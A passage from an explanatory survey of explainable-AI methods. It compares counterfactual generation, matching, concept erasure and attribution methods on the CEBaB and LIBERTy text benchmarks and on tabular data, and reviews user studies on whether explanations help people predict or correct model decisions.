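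A duty to supply some change that would have worked is far easier to meet than a duty to supply the smallest one. It is also easy to enforce, since a regulator with access to the network can check the change in one forward pass. A claim that no smaller change would have worked is harder to check. One counterexample refutes it, but confirming it may require an exhaustive search. Artelt and colleagues suggest that some types of classifier may be unsuitable where an exact answer matters. In that case, a lender could use a decision tree or a perceptron, for which the smallest change is easy to compute.

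Computational hardness is a poor reason to skip an exhaustive search when the application form is short, however. A laptop can run a small network on every combination of 20 yes-or-no entries in seconds. Even with 100 such entries, there are only 166,750 ways to change three or fewer. A lender could try them all and, if each still led to refusal, truthfully tell the applicant that no change to three or fewer entries would have led to approval.

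## Experiments that compare the methods directly

Explanation methods are harder to compare on accuracy than on the resources they need, because usually nobody knows the correct explanation. For text classifiers, researchers have addressed this by building datasets in which they can measure the effects of certain changes, then checking how well each method estimates those effects.

### A known effect as the reference

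Suppose a network reads a restaurant review and outputs the probabilities of a low, a middling and a high rating. The review praises the lobster and the decor but complains about a rude waiter. Someone rewrites it so that the waiter is friendly and nothing else changes. The effect of the service on the prediction is then

effect = f(rewritten review) − f(original review)

where f gives the three probabilities. Measuring the effect takes two forward passes. An explanation method has to estimate it without seeing the rewritten review.

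Service is a concept here, meaning a property of the text that may depend on many words. The table gives invented figures for two changes to the same review.

| Change | Low rating | Middling rating | High rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better service, measured effect | −0.1 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| Better service, estimate | −0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Worse decor, measured effect | 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Worse decor, estimate | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.1 |

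The error distance is the mean of three measures of how far an estimate is from the measured effect, so a perfect estimate would score 0. For the service, the ordinary (Euclidean) distance between the two rows is 0.24. The cosine distance, which compares only their directions, is also 0.24. The difference between their lengths, which ignores direction, is 0.09. The error distance is therefore 0.19.

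Some methods produce scores that are not on the scale of probabilities, so a second measure, order-faithfulness, uses only the order of the effects. Subtracting the decor's effect from the service's gives −0.3, −0.2 and 0.5 for the three ratings. Doing the same with the estimated effects gives −0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The signs agree for two of the three ratings, so the order-faithfulness is 0.67. A perfect score is 1, and guessing the signs would give about 0.5.

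### Reviews rewritten by people and by language models

*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first large dataset of this kind. Crowdworkers rewrote 2,299 reviews from the booking site OpenTable to change the description of the food, service, ambiance or noise, which produced 15,089 texts in all. Five other workers then labelled each text. The labels matched the intended change in 99% of cases.

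They also tried a very simple method called matching. To estimate the effect of better service, it finds another customer's review with good service and the same food, ambiance and noise, then subtracts the network's output for the original review from its output for this one. On a version of BERT trained to predict star ratings, matching had the lowest error, or tied for it, on all three distances. The method Elazar and colleagues used in amnesic probing, which repeatedly removes directions from the network's representation, tied with matching only on the distance that compares the direction of the effects. Methods based on concept vectors and Shapley values did worse. The comparison slightly favored matching, because it used information about whether the service was to become better or worse, and several of its competitors did not.

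Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, added language models that rewrite the review. They also trained an encoder that turns each review into a vector, so that similar vectors indicate good matches. The table gives the average error over five networks and 24 kinds of change, and the running time with one rewritten or matched text per review.

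| Method | Error, one text | Error, mean of ten texts | Seconds for one review | Seconds for 100 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, trained on human rewrites | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.84 | 84 |
| ChatGPT, shown three examples | 0.30 | 0.28 | 2.52 | 252 |
| ChatGPT, no examples | 0.32 | 0.29 | 2.45 | 245 |
| Matching, specially trained encoder | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.03 | 0.27 |
| Matching on predicted concepts | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 1.95 |

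Rewriting was clearly more accurate, but matching with the trained encoder was up to about 1,000 times faster. Some of that speed advantage comes from how the experimenters measured time. They calculated the ChatGPT times for 100 reviews by multiplying the time for one review by 100, so sending the requests in parallel would narrow the gap. The matching times also leave out the training of the encoder, for which ChatGPT had to write up to ten counterfactuals per training review. But the encoder needs to be trained only once and can then explain any number of networks.

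Gat and colleagues also proved that methods based on approximate counterfactuals are always order-faithful on average. The proof assumes that the network's output on a rewritten text equals its output on the true counterfactual plus an error with a mean of zero. The average estimate then equals the average effect, so the average estimates rank the effects correctly. An editor that consistently changes too little violates this assumption, so we cannot use the theorem to judge whether a particular language model's rewrites are good enough.

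### The LIBERTy benchmark

The reference text in CEBaB is what a crowdworker thought the reviewer would have written. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) replaces the crowdworkers with a structural causal model, so its reference texts are structural counterfactuals. The model's equations specify how the concepts in a text depend on each other, and GPT-4o turns the resulting values into text.

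One of their three datasets consists of invented interviews with nurses, from which a network predicts whether the nurse will experience violence at work. The equation for a nurse's department is

department = 0.5 × gender + 0.4 × race + 0.4 + noise

rounded to a whole number from 0 to 3. Gender is 1 for men and 0 for women, race is a code from 0 to 3, and department 1 is intensive care and 2 is psychiatry. Take a man with race code 0 and noise of 0.7. His value is 1.6, which rounds to 2, so he works in psychiatry. If he had been a woman, the value would have been 1.1, so she would have worked in intensive care. The counterfactual interview therefore changes the department as well as the gender. GPT-4o writes both interviews from the same template and the same invented personal background, without random sampling, so that nothing else about the process differs.

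The other two datasets are forum posts from which a network diagnoses migraine, sinusitis or influenza, and personal statements from which it rates job applicants. The texts average over 300 words, and each dataset has roughly 900 to 1,300 test pairs. Toker and colleagues explained five models: DeBERTa, T5 and a small Qwen model, which they trained for each task, and Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o, which they only prompted. They compared eight methods:

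- **Generated counterfactuals.** Gemini 1.5 Pro rewrites the text.
- **Five kinds of matching.** Each averages over the three most similar texts that have the new value of the concept. Three of them measure similarity with an encoder: a general one for sentences, a pretrained DeBERTa, and a DeBERTa trained on the same prediction task. The other two compare predicted concepts, either as exact values or as probabilities.
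- **Concept erasure.** A method called LEACE removes all linearly decodable information about a concept from the activations, and the estimate is the resulting change in output.
- **Concept attribution.** ConceptSHAP divides credit among concepts with Shapley values. It only ranks concepts for a whole dataset, so it is missing from the two tables below.

The first table gives the error distance, where lower is better.

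| Error distance | Average | Violence | Disease | Job applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching, encoder trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Matching, concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Matching, exact concept values | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Matching, sentence encoder | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Matching, pretrained DeBERTa | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
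| Generated counterfactuals | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Concept erasure | – | – | 0.65 | – |

The second gives the order-faithfulness, where higher is better.

| Order-faithfulness | Average | Violence | Disease | Job applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching, encoder trained on the task | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Matching, concept probabilities | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Matching, exact concept values | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
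| Matching, sentence encoder | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Matching, pretrained DeBERTa | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Generated counterfactuals | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| Concept erasure | – | – | 0.46 | – |

Erasure results are reported only for the disease data because the method needs a concept that can be absent. A post can omit any mention of a headache, but it is unclear what erasing a nurse's age would mean. Erasure also needs access to the activations, so its figures cover only the three trained models. For the same models and data, generated counterfactuals had an error distance of 0.59 and an order-faithfulness of 0.47, while the best matching method had 0.29 and 0.79. Erasure was slightly worse than generation overall, although it was better for T5.

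Ranking concepts over a whole dataset gave a similar result. Depending on the dataset, the best of the matching methods ordered 78% to 88% of concept pairs correctly, compared with 48% to 77% for generated counterfactuals. ConceptSHAP ordered only 33% to 45% correctly, which is worse than guessing.

The averages combine very different results for different models. The best matching method had an error of 0.16 for DeBERTa but 0.48 for GPT-4o. This gap is not surprising, since the method's encoder is also a DeBERTa trained on the same task, and so resembles the DeBERTa model it is explaining. For GPT-4o on job applicants, generated counterfactuals had a lower error than any kind of matching (0.43 against 0.50 at best), though not a better order. Matching is therefore likely to work less well for large commercial models than the average suggests.

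### Why the ranking reversed

Toker and colleagues attribute the reversal to how each benchmark obtained its reference. In CEBaB, people made small edits to short reviews, which is also what a language model does when asked for a counterfactual. They therefore think CEBaB tested how well the model imitates human editors. In LIBERTy, the reference follows from the equations. Gemini was not given these equations, so if it changed the nurse's gender and left him in psychiatry, it would miss part of the effect.

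This is probably part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it. Matching on exact concept values also searches for a nurse in the same department, and so misses the same part of the effect, yet it had a lower error than generation. Toker and colleagues mention another advantage of matching that fits this result better. The matched texts come from the same process as the reference texts, whereas Gemini's rewrites may differ from them in style or keep traces of the old value.

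Better instructions helped Gemini only a little. In a separate test on job applicants with the three trained models, telling it only which concept to change gave an error of 0.59. Also telling it which concepts to keep and which might change in response reduced the error to 0.57. Toker and colleagues call this second prompt the best of the four they tried and used it everywhere else, but another prompt did better on both measures. Its error was 0.54, and its order-faithfulness was 0.58, compared with 0.54 for the second prompt. The main results may therefore slightly understate how well generation works. However, the 0.03 difference in error between these two prompts is small compared with the gap between generation and the best matching method, whose average error for these models was 0.28.

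The two benchmarks also give different results for matching. In the experiments of Gat and colleagues, an encoder trained to predict the star rating was no better for finding a match than picking a random review with the right service (both had an error of 0.66). In LIBERTy, the same approach ranked first. We should therefore be cautious about assuming that either ranking holds for a new task.

The benchmarks also measure somewhat different effects. CEBaB changes one concept and holds the others fixed, while LIBERTy lets the others change in response. The editor of the cover letter faced the same choice earlier, between keeping netball and changing it to football.

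### What matching needs

Matching is an association-based method because it uses the network's outputs for existing texts, whereas running the network on a rewritten text is an intervention. In LIBERTy, matching gave better estimates of a causal effect than the intervention did. This was possible because similar texts with a different value of the concept were available and the experimenters knew which other concepts mattered.

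Both conditions can fail outside a benchmark. If hardly any of the applicants in a company's files are over 60, there may be no good match for estimating the effect of age. The error also depends heavily on the quality of the available texts. When Gat and colleagues added the human-written counterfactuals to the pool, the error of their best matching method fell from 0.52 to 0.09. Matching also requires labels for the concept of interest, and the best version in LIBERTy requires training an encoder on the task. If the matched texts also differ in an unrecorded way, the estimate will include the effect of that difference.

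### Synthetic texts and older models

Toker and colleagues argue that their equations need not be realistic, because the benchmark measures effects on a network's output, not effects in the world. That is a fair defence of the reference, but the ranking of methods could still depend on the texts. GPT-4o wrote all of them, which may make close matches unusually easy to find. Thirteen annotators judged the texts fluent and found 94% of the intended concept values in them, but only 85% in the dataset about job applicants. Some of the effects measured in that dataset therefore concern concepts that a reader could not find in the text.

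Also, the language models that generated the counterfactuals, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, date from 2024, and a current model might write much better ones. The results do not show that generation is inherently worse than matching.

LIBERTy can also measure a model's sensitivity to each concept by adding up the absolute changes in its output probabilities. For job applicants, GPT-4o had a sensitivity of 0.42 to race, 0.21 to gender and 0.36 to age, compared with 0.64, 0.37 and 0.91 for the label that the equations produce. Toker and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's developers trained it to ignore such characteristics. But for workplace violence, GPT-4o's sensitivity to race was 0.72, above the 0.48 for the equations and the highest of the five models. Llama's sensitivity to every concept in that dataset was between 0.21 and 0.23, so its low figures for race and gender are weak evidence of training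 against bias.

### Attributions and nearest counterfactuals on the same network

On tabular data, researchers have checked whether attributions and nearest counterfactuals pick out the same features. Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, argue that the two need not agree because they measure different things. A feature is necessary if changing it alone changes the decision, and sufficient if keeping it guarantees the decision whatever values the other features take.

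One example from Mothilal and colleagues, put in terms of a loan, is a lender that gives 4 points for a job, 1 for owning a home and 1 for a guarantor, and requires 5 for approval. An applicant with all three has 6 points. The job is necessary, because without it the applicant would have only 2. Neither the home nor the guarantor is necessary, because the applicant would still have 5 without either one. No single feature is sufficient, since even the job alone gives only 4. For real networks, Mothilal and colleagues measure necessity by how often changing a feature alters the decision, and sufficiency by how often the decision stays the same when everything else changes. They associate counterfactuals with necessity, and LIME and SHAP mainly with sufficiency.

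They then compared LIME and SHAP with Wachter's search and DiCE, which looks for several different counterfactuals, on income and loan data. The features that LIME and SHAP ranked highest were often neither necessary nor sufficient. On two of the three datasets, it was easier to find counterfactuals by changing features outside the top three than by changing the top three. This comparison is somewhat unfair to LIME and SHAP, because a search outside the top three can have many more features to change. The German credit data, for example, have 20 features, which leaves 17 for that search.

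The methods disagreed most sharply about a network that predicted hospital admissions from more than 200 features. DiCE gave the most importance to measurements taken at triage, LIME to the patient's main complaint and SHAP to demographic features. LIME and SHAP also disagreed with each other on many features, as did the two counterfactual methods, so the disagreement was not simply between attributions and counterfactuals. Oddly, changing the feature LIME ranked third produced more counterfactuals than changing the one it ranked first. An analyst who used only one of these methods could easily have misjudged what the network relied on.

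Counting how often each feature changes in a set of counterfactuals gives importance scores. The later paper *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) proves that these scores equal Shapley values under certain conditions on the counterfactuals. The refused applicant from earlier, with an income of 4 and savings of 1, illustrates why conditions are needed. If the counterfactual is an income of 4 and savings of 3, and we use it as the baseline for Shapley values of the yes-or-no decision, both methods give all the credit to savings, the only feature that changed. If the counterfactual were instead an income of 6 and savings of 3, counting changes would credit both features, but the Shapley value of income would still be zero.

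*Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) uses this kind of baseline to make attributions more useful as advice. On three public datasets, these attributions were a better guide to useful changes than those from existing methods. They still had to come with a direction of change, because an applicant cannot tell from a large score for savings whether to raise or lower them.

Counterfactuals can also test attributions. The usual test deletes the words with the highest scores and measures how much the output changes, but a language model's output may change because the sentence is broken rather than because those words are missing. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) proposes using a generator to produce fluent altered texts instead. For time series, Zheng and colleagues let the counterfactual change only the parts that the attribution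 has marked, which keeps the search from adding noise elsewhere in the series. But the two explanations then agree by design, so their agreement is not evidence that either is right.

Sometimes the two kinds of explanation have no common measure. The benchmark of recommendation systems by Nguyen and colleagues includes methods that score each past purchase and methods that name a set of purchases to remove. It tests the scores by removing purchases from most to least important and recording how soon the recommended item drops out of the list. It tests a set by removing all its purchases at once and checking whether the item is gone. The two results can't be converted into each other, so the benchmark ranks methods within each format.

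### Experiments with people

An explanation can be accurate without helping anyone. Experimenters have tested whether explanations help by having people predict a model's output, catch its mistakes or make their own decisions.

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) tested whether explanations help people predict a classifier's output. In the study, 32 trained participants made over 2,100 predictions about classifiers of text and tabular data. They saw explanations while learning about a classifier but not during the test. LIME improved participants' accuracy on tabular data by about 11 percentage points. Showing them how to edit an input until its label changed, which is close to giving a nearest counterfactual, had no clear benefit. Participants' ratings of an explanation did not predict how much it helped them.

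*How People Reason with Counterfactual and Causal Explanations for AI Decisions* (Celar and Byrne, 2023) reports four experiments with a total of 731 people. The experiments compared counterfactual statements, such as "if you had asked for a lower amount, the lender would have approved the loan", with causal statements, such as "the lender refused because you asked for a high amount". Participants found the counterfactual statements more helpful but were no better at predicting the system's decisions with them. The counterfactual statements did improve accuracy more when participants made their own decisions about the cases. An experiment with 127 people (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) also found that counterfactual statements were no better than causal ones for prediction, though they were better than no explanation.

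There is less evidence on whether explanations help people catch a model's mistakes. Lee and Chew (2023), in *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI*, had seven therapists and ten laypeople assess how well stroke patients moved, with advice from a model that was sometimes wrong. Counterfactuals reduced reliance on the wrong advice by 21% compared with highlighting the important features. With 17 participants, the size of this effect is very uncertain. Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, ran randomised experiments and found something closer to the opposite. When people predicted whether defendants would reoffend, a task they felt they knew something about, showing each feature's contribution met more of the researchers' criteria for a good explanation. Counterfactuals did not seem to help people trust the model when it was right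 and distrust it when it was wrong. On a task about forest types, which few participants knew anything about, many of the explanations met none of the criteria.

Neither of the user studies described earlier, by Adebayo and colleagues and by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, compared attributions with counterfactuals.

People may also need a different kind of counterfactual from the kind that scores best on benchmarks. Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, had novices play a game in which they chose plants to feed to imaginary animals and then saw what choice would have made the animals thrive. Players who saw the counterfactual nearest to their own choice learned to choose better than players whose counterfactual also had to resemble the training data. The two groups rated their explanations about equally in a survey after the game.
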